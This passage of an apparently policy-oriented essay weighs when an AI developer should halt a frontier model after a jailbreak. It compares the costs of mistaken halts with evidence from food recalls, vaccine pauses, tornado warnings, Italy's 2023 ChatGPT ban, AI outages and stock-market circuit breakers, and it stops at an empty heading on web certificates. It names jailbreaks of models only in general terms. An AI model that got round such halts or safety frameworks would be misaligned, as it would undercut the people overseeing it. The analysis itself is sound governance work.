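With such wording, a company could keep a model running after almost any jailbreak, or withdraw it after a trivial one, without breaking its promise. Outsiders could not tell whether it had followed its own policy. Some companies have revised their frameworks since that study, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth". It found that the documents were fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

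A company can name the person who decides on a halt, and how many hours that person has to decide, even if it cannot predict which failures will require one. That uncertainty is a fair reason for loose wording about the trigger itself. Nobody knew in 2025 what a serious jailbreak of a 2026 model would look like, and a precise rule based on the wrong measure could force a pointless halt or excuse a company from a necessary one. California can also fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to avoid firm promises.

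Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must meet a stated standard, or the company pauses development or deployment until they do. For example, a company might commit that the safeguards on a model with expert-level cyber abilities will block a given share of dangerous requests in a standard test. If a public jailbreak pushed the share below that level, and no narrower measure restored it within a set number of hours, the company would withdraw the model. Someone would still have to choose the share and the number of hours, based on the factors in the threshold formula. A model that hospitals and banks rely on should get more time than a three-day-old release, unless leaving it running would also do much more harm.

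## What mistaken halts cost

To set a sensible threshold for halting a model, a developer needs to know how much harm a halt does, and nobody has measured this for a frontier model that many organisations rely on. The nearest evidence comes from food recalls, vaccine pauses, weather warnings and ordinary AI outages. Some of the harm is direct, such as discarded food or idle programmers. Halts can also reduce trust, because people who have been through a false alarm may take the next warning less seriously.

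### Four kinds of false alarm

People call a halt a false alarm for at least four reasons. The hazard may never have existed, it may have come from a different product, or it may have been too limited to justify stopping everyone. The halt may also have been reasonable on the evidence at the time, but the harm never came.

On 2 August 2013 the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra began a precautionary recall of 38 tonnes of whey protein concentrate, an ingredient in infant formula and sports drinks, over a hazard that did not exist. AgResearch, a state-owned research institute, had reported that bacteria from a product containing the concentrate were probably *Clostridium botulinum*, which causes botulism. According to Fonterra, government tests established on 28 August that the bacteria were *Clostridium sporogenes*, which is harmless.

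The mistake lasted 26 days. It was expensive because other manufacturers had already used the concentrate in their own products. Reuters' *New Zealand government, Fonterra ill-prepared for 2013 dairy recall* (2014) describes a recall of millions of products made by the French company Danone and others. One Danone subsidiary recalled 67,000 cans of formula, according to the NZ Herald. Fonterra produced nearly 90 per cent of New Zealand's dairy output. The New Zealand government's *Report on New Zealand’s Dairy Food Safety Regulatory System* concludes that the all-clear came too late to prevent significant economic and reputational harm. In 2017 an arbitration tribunal ordered Fonterra to pay Danone €105 million.

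Recalling infant formula over probable botulism was defensible, but the losses grew with each day spent waiting for a conclusive test. Halting a model sold through an API would spread losses in much the same way, since it would also disable the products other companies have built on the model.

In 2008 US health officials blamed the wrong food for a real outbreak of *Salmonella*. The outbreak caused 1,500 identified cases in the United States and Canada, with 308 people in hospital and two deaths, according to NEJM Clinician. In early June officials pointed to tomatoes, because interviews with patients had linked the illness to eating them raw. Investigators later found the outbreak strain in jalapeño and serrano peppers. The study *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* reports that tracing the tomatoes back through their suppliers did not lead to a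 common source. Nobody ever found a contaminated tomato, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Tomatoes and peppers are often served in the same dishes, such as salsa, so investigators relying on interviews alone can easily confuse them.

The FDA warned people about raw jalapeños on 9 July and lifted its tomato advisory on 17 July. Growing Produce's *Lessons Learned From 2008 Food Safety Scare* puts the growers' loss at $150 million. Farm Progress' *Tomato growers determined to avoid another salmonella debacle* says California alone may have lost up to $550 million. Both are trade publications, and their figures differ enough to suggest that such estimates are rough.

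Blaming the wrong product also leaves the contaminated one on sale. Shops could keep selling the contaminated peppers for about a month after the warning about tomatoes. New illnesses had peaked between mid-May and mid-June, so the error probably caused fewer illnesses than a month's delay would have earlier in the outbreak.

The pause of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine was a response to a real but rare harm. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* reports that the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the pause on 13 April 2021, after six reports of blood clots in the veins of the brain, all in women aged 18 to 48. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then. The agencies ended the pause ten days later and added a warning about the clots.

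A pause limited to younger women would have kept the vaccine available to most adults, but six cases were too few to show that everyone else was safe. The agencies also needed to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these clots worse. Whether the pause was a false alarm is also debatable, because in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine over the same risk, mainly to adults who could not or would not take another vaccine.

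A forecaster who sees strong rotation in a storm is right to warn people about a tornado, even if none touches down. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are followed by no tornado. Unlike Fonterra's whey, the rotating storm was dangerous, and the people in its path avoided harm by luck.

These errors have different remedies, and the last has none that is free.

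| Kind of false alarm | How it might happen with an AI model | What would make it rarer |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | A test mistakes harmless answers for dangerous ones | A second test that does not share the first one's weaknesses |
| Wrong product blamed | The developer halts the model for a fault in the software around it | Reproducing the failure, and continuing to look for other causes during the halt |
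| Halt wider than needed | Everyone loses the model over a flaw in one feature or subject | A narrower measure built and tested beforehand |
| Reasonable halt, no harm | The developer halts over a published jailbreak that no attacker then uses | Only a higher threshold, which would also miss more real emergencies |

A developer that reprimands staff for every halt that proves unnecessary will teach them to wait too long.

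### Trust after a false alarm

Direct losses end soon after service resumes, but lost trust can weaken the response to later warnings. The vaccine pauses of 2021 are a good test because governments depended on people being willing to get vaccinated, and researchers could count how many did.

Several European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March 2021, while others kept using it. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared how vaccination changed in the two groups, a design called difference-in-differences. It found no significant difference afterwards in first or second doses, whether of AstraZeneca's vaccine or of all COVID-19 vaccines combined. People turned away from the AstraZeneca vaccine to a similar extent in both groups. The comparison would miss any damage that crossed borders, because people in countries that never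 paused could still read about the blood clots and about the pauses in neighbouring countries.

The American evidence is more mixed. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large online surveys of US adults covering the time before, during and after the Johnson & Johnson pause. Two-thirds of respondents had heard of the pause. Some unvaccinated people said it made them less willing to get vaccinated, and this group was less inclined to get any of the COVID-19 vaccines, not only Johnson & Johnson's. People's reactions depended on how much they trusted the health authorities.

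Hesitancy among the unvaccinated rose before and during the pause and then levelled off. This is weak evidence against the pause, because the share of hesitant people among the unvaccinated can rise even if nobody changes their mind, as willing people get vaccinated and leave the group. The surveys' conclusion was that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

*Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* reports what two groups of unvaccinated adults, recruited online between 19 and 23 April during the pause, thought of the CDC's explanation. The first group included only people with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Such a sample is useful for improving an announcement but can't show how the pause affected vaccination nationally.

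These studies suggest that one well-explained pause does little lasting damage. Repeated false alarms may be worse, and the best evidence on them comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that comparable tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

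Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. The actual record in their county predicted neither their estimates nor whether they took shelter. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

Neither result is decisive. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. It is reasonable to expect frequent false alarms to make people less attentive, but not to assume that the effect will be large.

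The comparison with tornado sirens is also limited because users can't ignore the halt of a hosted model the way residents can ignore a siren. After mistaken halts, the developer's own executives and on-call engineers, who decide whether a report deserves a halt, might dismiss later reports.

Customers can respond to a mistaken halt by switching to other models. After the Fable 5 suspension, one consultancy advised companies to consider open models that they control themselves. A customer that follows this advice avoids interruptions, but the developer also can't halt that customer's model when a halt is justified. If unnecessary halts drive enough customers to open-weight models, the developer's next halt will stop less misuse.

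### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is the closest thing to an experiment on losing an AI service. On 31 March the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept access, so economists could compare their public activity on GitHub with that of programmers in Italy.

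Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user made a release, a version of a program that is ready for others to install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, about half the average of 2.4 per cent. The effect was gone by the third business day. Other measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did the releases of users who listed no organisation.

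The economists replaced this paper a year later, and the main result did not hold. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. However, users became about a third less likely to close an issue (GitHub's term for a logged bug or request) on a given day, from a low starting point.

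Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This is probably because ChatGPT made many mistakes in early 2023, and beginners were less able to spot them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

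Many Italians also found a way round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots were still available. The results therefore reflect the effects of inconvenience more than those of a complete loss of AI help.

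Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over 16 weeks instead of eight working days. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, and measured output by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 per cent. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less often. Knowledge sharing, such as reviewing colleagues' code, rose by 9.6 per cent once access returned.

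Bonabi and colleagues argue that the shorter study ended too soon, because software goes through cycles of design, writing and testing that last longer than a few days. This explains why a small loss might take weeks to appear, but it does not fully explain why the studies disagree about beginners, whose output benefited most from ChatGPT in the longer study. The longer study measured activity more than quality, so some of the extra output may have been the faulty code that worried Kreitmeir and Raschky. Together, the studies support an estimated loss of a few per cent over a month, but no firm figure for the first days.

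### Investors during ChatGPT outages

Ordinary outages also let researchers measure how much people depend on a model, because they usually begin for technical reasons unrelated to what users are doing. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell when ChatGPT was down, especially for companies that had just published news and those with many short-term institutional shareholders. Prices also moved less, which suggests that fewer people were trading on fresh information. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the drop in trading at roughly 6 per cent of New York Stock Exchange volume across eight major outages between February and August 2023.

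*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar result for small investors. During 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, their trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that had adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 per cent a year more than other funds after adjusting for risk, and it also used outages to help identify these gains.

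The economy probably loses less than a 6 per cent fall in trading suggests, because an investor may make the trade an hour later, and part of what one trader gains from faster analysis comes from the person on the other side. The studies are better evidence of how quickly professionals came to rely on ChatGPT, which was less than a year old during the outages that Cheng and colleagues examined. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's outage shutting down the market are unwarranted, because large institutions use several tools.

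### Outages in the age of agents

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 AI outages since January 2025, provides the most detailed recent evidence. For the 17 developers of foundation models, Wu counts 709 disruptions that affected programmers and lasted between one hour and a day. At least one of these developers was having such a disruption in about one of every seven hours.

Wu matched the outages to automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone installs a new trading program and when that program trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts installing new programs fell by a third. It was down by a similar amount two days later, probably because the outage had also delayed work at earlier stages. Three days after the outage, it appeared to rise above normal, though that could be chance. Over the four days, the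 shortfall was about 15 per cent, only just distinguishable from zero.

Trading programs that were already running continued normally. They have to act within milliseconds, so they don't consult a language model, which takes seconds to respond. The outage delayed only new work.

This is probably close to the least disruption a halt can cause. A customer-service agent or a coding agent needs the model for every step and stops when the model does. Research that Wu cites on customer-support staff found that employees who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, because they had learned from it. But those employees were still doing the job themselves, so a company can infer little from them about what happens when agents have been doing the job.

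The outages were also much shorter than a serious halt might be. Anthropic's 303 disruptions in the registry lasted less than three hours on average, and 838 hours in total over 22 months. A single halt as long as Fable 5's would last about 18 days, or 432 hours. Programmers can catch up on work delayed by a few hours, but after two or three weeks some of it will have missed its deadline, and customers may have gone elsewhere.

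Whether customers can switch to another model matters at least as much. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once. KIberblick's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) reports that Claude's problems lasted almost three hours and that people working with coding agents had no obvious alternative. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) adds that Gemini was also affected. None of the three companies KIberblick covered publicly gave a cause. Halting one model leaves its rivals running, but if they have the same flaw or can't absorb its users, customers could be without an alternative for much longer than they were that day.

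The 2023 figures probably understate the cost today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and most people used it in a separate window, copying answers by hand. Its mistakes offset some of its benefits. Users also couldn't get around a worldwide halt by connecting through another country with a virtual private network. Dependence has grown too. METR (2026) reported in February that it was struggling to run an experiment on programmers' productivity because many more of them were declining to take part in a study that would require working without AI. Their refusals show a strong preference for working with AI, but don't measure how much less they would produce without it.

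Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that days with exceptionally many user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from the internet-testing company Ookla. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The measure exaggerates the rise in disruption for any fast-growing service because it compares each day with that service's median over the whole period, and the same fault draws more complaints once the service has more users. Still, the growing number of people affected matters most when estimating the harm from a halt.

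Losing the model might, however, reduce the amount of code written by far more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains from AI on individual programming tasks have led to much smaller gains in released software, because people still have to do other parts of the work. But they also estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so a company that has organised its work around agents may struggle to replace them with people at short notice.

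Businesses' own estimates of what downtime costs are far higher than anything in the academic studies. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) collects several of them. In one 2024 survey, more than 90 per cent of medium and large companies put the cost of an hour's downtime above $300,000. In another, from 2025, a fifth of respondents said their latest significant outage had cost more than $1 million. These figures are self-reported and cover computer systems in general, including payment and ordering systems that a company cannot trade without. Multiplying $300,000 by the number of a model's business customers would therefore greatly overstate the cost of most halts.

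A developer could get a better estimate by asking its customers whether they use the model for work that can't wait, whether they have tested a replacement, and how long they could manage without the model or a replacement. A hospital that can switch models in ten minutes would lose little, but one that has never tested a replacement might need weeks to switch.

### Why missed alarms count for less

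Missed alarms also cause harm, but people seldom weigh that harm and these losses equally. Tomato growers could add up their lost sales, but nobody could identify which patients would have stayed well if officials had warned about peppers in June.

A successful halt makes the comparison harder still, because it prevents the damage that would have shown it was needed. Suppose a developer halts a model six times, for a day each time, and each halt costs $20 million. Five of the halts prove unnecessary, and the sixth prevents an attack that would have done $200 million of damage. The halts have saved $80 million overall, but the accounts will show a loss of $120 million. If nobody learns of the planned attack, all six halts will look like false alarms.

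The harm from leaving a model on can also be hard to see. If a jailbroken model helps someone write malware, the victim may never learn which model was used, and the developer may never hear about the attack. But customers notice an outage within minutes and know whom to blame. A company guided by the complaints it receives will be too slow to halt. Manufacturers that delay recalls have a similar incentive.

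Public officials can have the opposite bias. A regulator who allows a product that then kills people will face an inquiry, while the losses from an unnecessary ban are spread over many people who may not know what they have missed. In June 2026 the officials who wanted Fable 5 offline would have shared the blame for an attack, but they did not have to compensate Anthropic's customers. Decision-makers tend to give most weight to the errors they can be blamed for.

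A judge asked for a temporary injunction faces a similar problem, because the judge must often decide before anyone knows who is right. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* traces one approach to the legal scholar John Leubsdorf. Under this approach, the judge compares the harm from wrongly granting the order with the harm from wrongly refusing it, and considers how likely each mistake is. The threshold formula applies the same comparison to the decision to halt a model.

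The comparison will be fairer if the developer writes down its estimates of both harms before it halts the model. Afterwards, it can look for evidence of what the halt prevented. Logs from before the halt may show how many accounts were using the jailbreak and how fast that number was growing. During the halt, the servers could refuse every request but briefly record those that match the known attack, if privacy rules allow it. A hundred attempts from unrelated accounts would suggest that the halt had prevented some attacks. Finding no attempts would be weaker evidence that it had prevented none, because attackers who knew the model was off would have had no reason to try.

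## Automatic halts in stock markets and web certificates

An automatic rule keeps fear of blame out of the decision to halt because the condition is set in advance. Stock exchanges have had such rules since 1988, and the companies that issue web certificates follow one for security faults. Exchanges can reliably stop trading, but the evidence that halts calm markets is weak and contradictory. The certificate rule has forced companies to choose between breaking it and cutting off websites over faults that had done no known harm.

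### The case for a pause

In a crash, many investors want to sell at once while potential buyers hold back. In 1991 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein suggested that buyers may ignore even cheap shares because they can't tell what price their orders will get when prices are moving fast. Subrahmanyam explains in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, that a halt could help by letting orders build up while trading is stopped. The exchange then matches them together, so buyers face less uncertainty and more of them take part.

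A halt also gives investors who have borrowed against their shares time to find cash. Otherwise, their brokers may sell the shares to recover the loans, which pushes prices down further.

The economist Eugene Fama objected that prices may be falling for a good reason. If companies are worth less than they were yesterday, a halt only delays the fall, and nobody can see what their shares are worth in the meantime. A rule based on price alone can't distinguish panic from bad news, because prices fall in both cases.

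### How expecting a halt can bring it closer

Investors who expect a trading halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold for the halt. Subrahmanyam modelled this "magnet effect" in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show that it can arise even in a market with no other flaws. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) work through the argument with numbers in an earlier draft.

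In the model, two investors trade a single stock over one day. The stock represents the whole market and pays its owners a sum at the end of the day. News during the day changes how large that sum is likely to be. One investor judges the prospects correctly, while the other is too pessimistic and, at the start of the day, expects a payment about 2 per cent smaller.

Without a circuit breaker, the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. The price settles between their two valuations, and the richer investor has more influence on it:

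1 ÷ price = (optimist's share of wealth ÷ optimist's valuation) + (pessimist's share of wealth ÷ pessimist's valuation)

Suppose the optimist owns 90 per cent of the wealth and values the stock at $100, while the pessimist values it at $98. The price is then about $99.80.

Under a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day after a 5 per cent fall, an investor who still owes money at closure can't sell if more bad news arrives, and could be ruined. The optimist therefore has to sell the extra shares to repay the loan before the market closes. The pessimist will buy them only at $98, so the market closes at the pessimist's valuation, although the pessimist owns just a tenth of the wealth.

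Both investors expect this. As the price nears the threshold, the optimist starts to sell, and each piece of bad news moves the price further than it otherwise would. In the draft's main example, a quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is 6 per cent a day, about twice what it would be without the circuit breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, when investors would be stuck for less time, it is 4.5 per cent. Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

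In the example, the circuit breaker makes a gap of more than 6.5 per cent between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, but it makes gaps of 4.5 to 6.5 per cent more likely. The model also implies that anyone who chooses a threshold using records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it, because investors behave differently once the rule is in place.

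These results depend on strong assumptions. The market in the model stays closed until the end of the day, whereas most US halts last 15 minutes. Prices in the model can also fall by any amount in an instant, which is why the optimist must give up all borrowing. When Chen and colleagues limited how far prices could fall, the effects remained if the optimist owned 30 or 60 per cent of the wealth but reversed at 90 per cent, the share in the main example. The published paper adds that a circuit breaker makes investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

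Chen and colleagues also tested the model on trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster the closer it got. This fits the model, but the market is closest to a threshold after a large fall, and large falls tend to raise volatility anyway.

In a 2001 laboratory experiment, Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman had volunteers trade an artificial asset with no circuit breaker, with temporary halts, or with a rule that could end the session. The prospect of a closure made people trade sooner, which is known as the magnet effect. But the circuit breakers did not move prices closer to the asset's true value or further from it. Hurried trading may therefore do little damage, at least among volunteers with small sums at stake.

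Some well-informed investors may instead trade less to avoid triggering a halt themselves. *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997) models this behavior and finds that it makes trading more expensive for small investors.

### Fixed rules against judgement

*On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) compares automatic halts with those that officials order case by case. In a later review, Subrahmanyam restates the argument and cautiously favours leaving halts to officials' judgement.

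Officials can look at why prices are falling, then stop trading if buyers have vanished or leave the market open if investors are reacting sensibly to bad news. They can also take volatility into account, since a fall that is alarming in a quiet market may be ordinary in a volatile one. Nobody knows exactly when officials will act, so traders have no fixed threshold to sell before prices reach, and the magnet effect should be weaker.

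A drawback of letting officials decide when to halt trading is that investors may fear arbitrary halts. Small investors may fear them most because they know least about how regulators work. Subrahmanyam recommends that officials keep this power but rarely use it. Any automatic rule should respond only to extreme falls and apply to all connected markets at once.

US exchanges often use discretion to halt trading in individual shares. Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018), in *Why can’t I trade?*, studied such halts between 2012 and 2015 and found at least five on 97 per cent of trading days. Prices moved by 11 per cent on average around them, yet outsiders did not know how exchanges made the decision. When officials use discretion daily without explanation, it loses much of the advantage that Subrahmanyam claimed for it.

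A middle course is to keep the rule automatic but change what it measures. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a halt that depends on volatility instead of price has a weaker side effect on volatility. Vereckey reports that Chen likewise advises regulators to look for direct evidence that the market has stopped working, because price is a poor sign of it.

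### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first level and then, seven minutes after trading resumed, the second. It reached both again on 7 January, ending the session after half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

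China's market-wide circuit breaker is the clearest case of one that seems to have made things worse. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) used prices recorded at very short intervals and found that the index moved faster as it approached the threshold for a halt. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation.

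The design probably explains much of this. Chinese shares were volatile, so a 5 per cent fall was not extraordinary. Once trading resumed, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop it until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. But two days are little evidence, and both came during a sell-off that might have continued under any rule.

### The American record

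The first market-wide halt in the United States, on 27 October 1997, followed a similar course. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 4.5 per cent. It resumed half an hour later, but within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen far enough to end trading for the day.

The threshold had become much easier to trigger than its designers intended. The exchanges had defined it in points on the Dow, and in 1988 the original 250 points was a fall of 12 per cent. The Dow then rose so much that by October 1997 even a higher threshold of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10 per cent.

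That threshold proved too high in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9 per cent in a quarter of an hour and rebounded within minutes, so the fall never triggered the market-wide halt, even though some shares briefly traded at one cent. At about 2:45 p.m., around when the recovery began, a separate safeguard stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. The timing suggests that a short pause can help when automated trading has run out of buyers, though one episode can't establish this. Exchanges later lowered the first threshold to the present 7 per cent.

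The pandemic next tested the market-wide circuit breakers in March 2020, when they halted trading four times. The main account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, the brokers' regulator FINRA and advisers from large trading firms.

| Date | Time the halt began | S&P 500 at its lowest that day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
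| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Individual shares that then moved fast enough to trigger their own five-minute pauses were usually rising. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion in a study of the same four days. According to the summary carried by DerivSource, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased, on average, after the halts.

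Both studies come from the industry that runs the circuit breakers. Chen disagrees, telling Vereckey that the data showed no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market before the halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them. The index also fell further after each halt. Those falls don't mean the halts failed, because halts are meant to keep trading orderly, not to raise prices. But they do leave little visible benefit to justify the interruption.

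The Working Group found no magnet effect. It pointed out that on 11 March the index fell 6.1 per cent without reaching the 7 per cent threshold, and that after the halts the index stopped falling at various levels short of the next threshold, 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, after S&P 500 futures had hit their limit overnight, so investors had hardly any time to rush to sell before a halt. The market fell gradually towards the threshold only on 18 March.

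The report is more convincing on how the halts were carried out. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds promptly each time. The weak point was the one manual step. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to hear of each halt on a conference call before they could stop trading in their futures. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

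When the New York Stock Exchange proposed making the rule permanent, the SEC (2022) questioned the proposal because it included no continuing review of the design and didn't require the exchange to take part in tests. Under an amended version the SEC described, the exchange must join every industry-wide test, and exchanges must report on any future halt and recommend changes.

### Pauses in single shares

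On 24 August 2015 the S&P 500 fell about 5 per cent soon after the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But the rule for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 five-minute pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to its value. Professional traders keep the two in line by buying one and selling the other, but they couldn't do so safely while some of the shares had stopped trading or not yet opened. Although each pause followed the rule correctly, together they helped to push the prices of some funds far below the value of their holdings.

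Pauses on other days look less harmful. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two large European exchanges and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. This was true whether or not the exchange published its thresholds, and whether there was a lot of high-speed automated trading or only a little.

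Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found in 2019 that the trading pauses US exchanges introduced after the flash crash had mixed effects. They used detailed Nasdaq order records and a difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of the pauses from that of the surrounding price swings. Pauses tended to break runs of rising or falling prices and helped prices reflect information, but they increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that a pause can protect investors from trading at an absurd price without calming the market.

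### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently used circuit breakers most heavily. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, stays at least 8 per cent below the previous close for one minute. According to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026), the halt on 26 June was the fifth of the year and the eleventh in the KOSPI's history. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the year's total had reached at least ten by 6 November.

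The exchange also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which stops only computerised program trading for five minutes when index futures move by 5 per cent. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) counts 43 sidecars in the KOSPI by late July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Stocks often kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered the full circuit breaker.

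The index moved differently after each full halt, so the rule could appear to work or to fail depending on which day is considered. On 4 March trading stopped with the index down about 8 per cent, and according to MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) it lost 12 per cent that day. After the halt five days later, the index recovered part of its loss, and Financial News (2026) reported it down 6.5 per cent in mid-afternoon. On 26 June it was still down 8.4 per cent more than an hour after trading resumed.

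The halts didn't stop the longer decline. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports the index at about 4,920 during the halt on 6 November, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports it at 4,211 on 23 November. Investors had come to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and a 20-minute halt gave them no reason to change their minds. Halts meant for rare emergencies had also become regular, because the market had grown more volatile while the threshold had stayed the same.

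### Why the studies disagree

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) finds the research on circuit breakers mixed, with a slight tilt against them. Part of the disagreement arises because studies look at different kinds of circuit breaker. Investors often have reason to worry about a threshold close to the size of ordinary price swings, as in China, but seldom plan around a distant one. Being unable to sell until the next day is also much worse than waiting a few minutes, which may be why Clapham found no rush comparable to the one in China. The traders differ too, since individuals dominate the Chinese market and may react to an approaching halt quite differently from the firms that trade by computer in Europe.

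A harder problem is that market-wide halts happen only on days when prices fall sharply, so researchers can't use ordinary days to estimate what would have happened without the halt. Prices often bounce back after a very large fall, so the halt may not have caused a recovery that follows it. More bad news may also arrive after a halt, as in March 2020, and make a useful halt look ineffective.

One way to test whether halts calm trading is to compare them with similar price moves that no halt followed. Subrahmanyam's review describes a 1994 study by Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin that did this for individual shares in New York, calling the moves without a halt "pseudo halts". Volatility was higher for a day after the real halts than after the pseudo halts, and trading volume was higher for three days. This suggests that halts don't calm trading, but it isn't conclusive. Officials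 presumably halted the shares with the most important news, which would have kept prices moving anyway.

It is therefore safer to cite circuit breakers only as evidence that exchanges can stop trading quickly and everywhere when prices fall to a known level. Whether the halt leaves investors better off depends on how the circuit breaker is designed and on why prices were falling.

### A 24-hour rule for faulty web certificates

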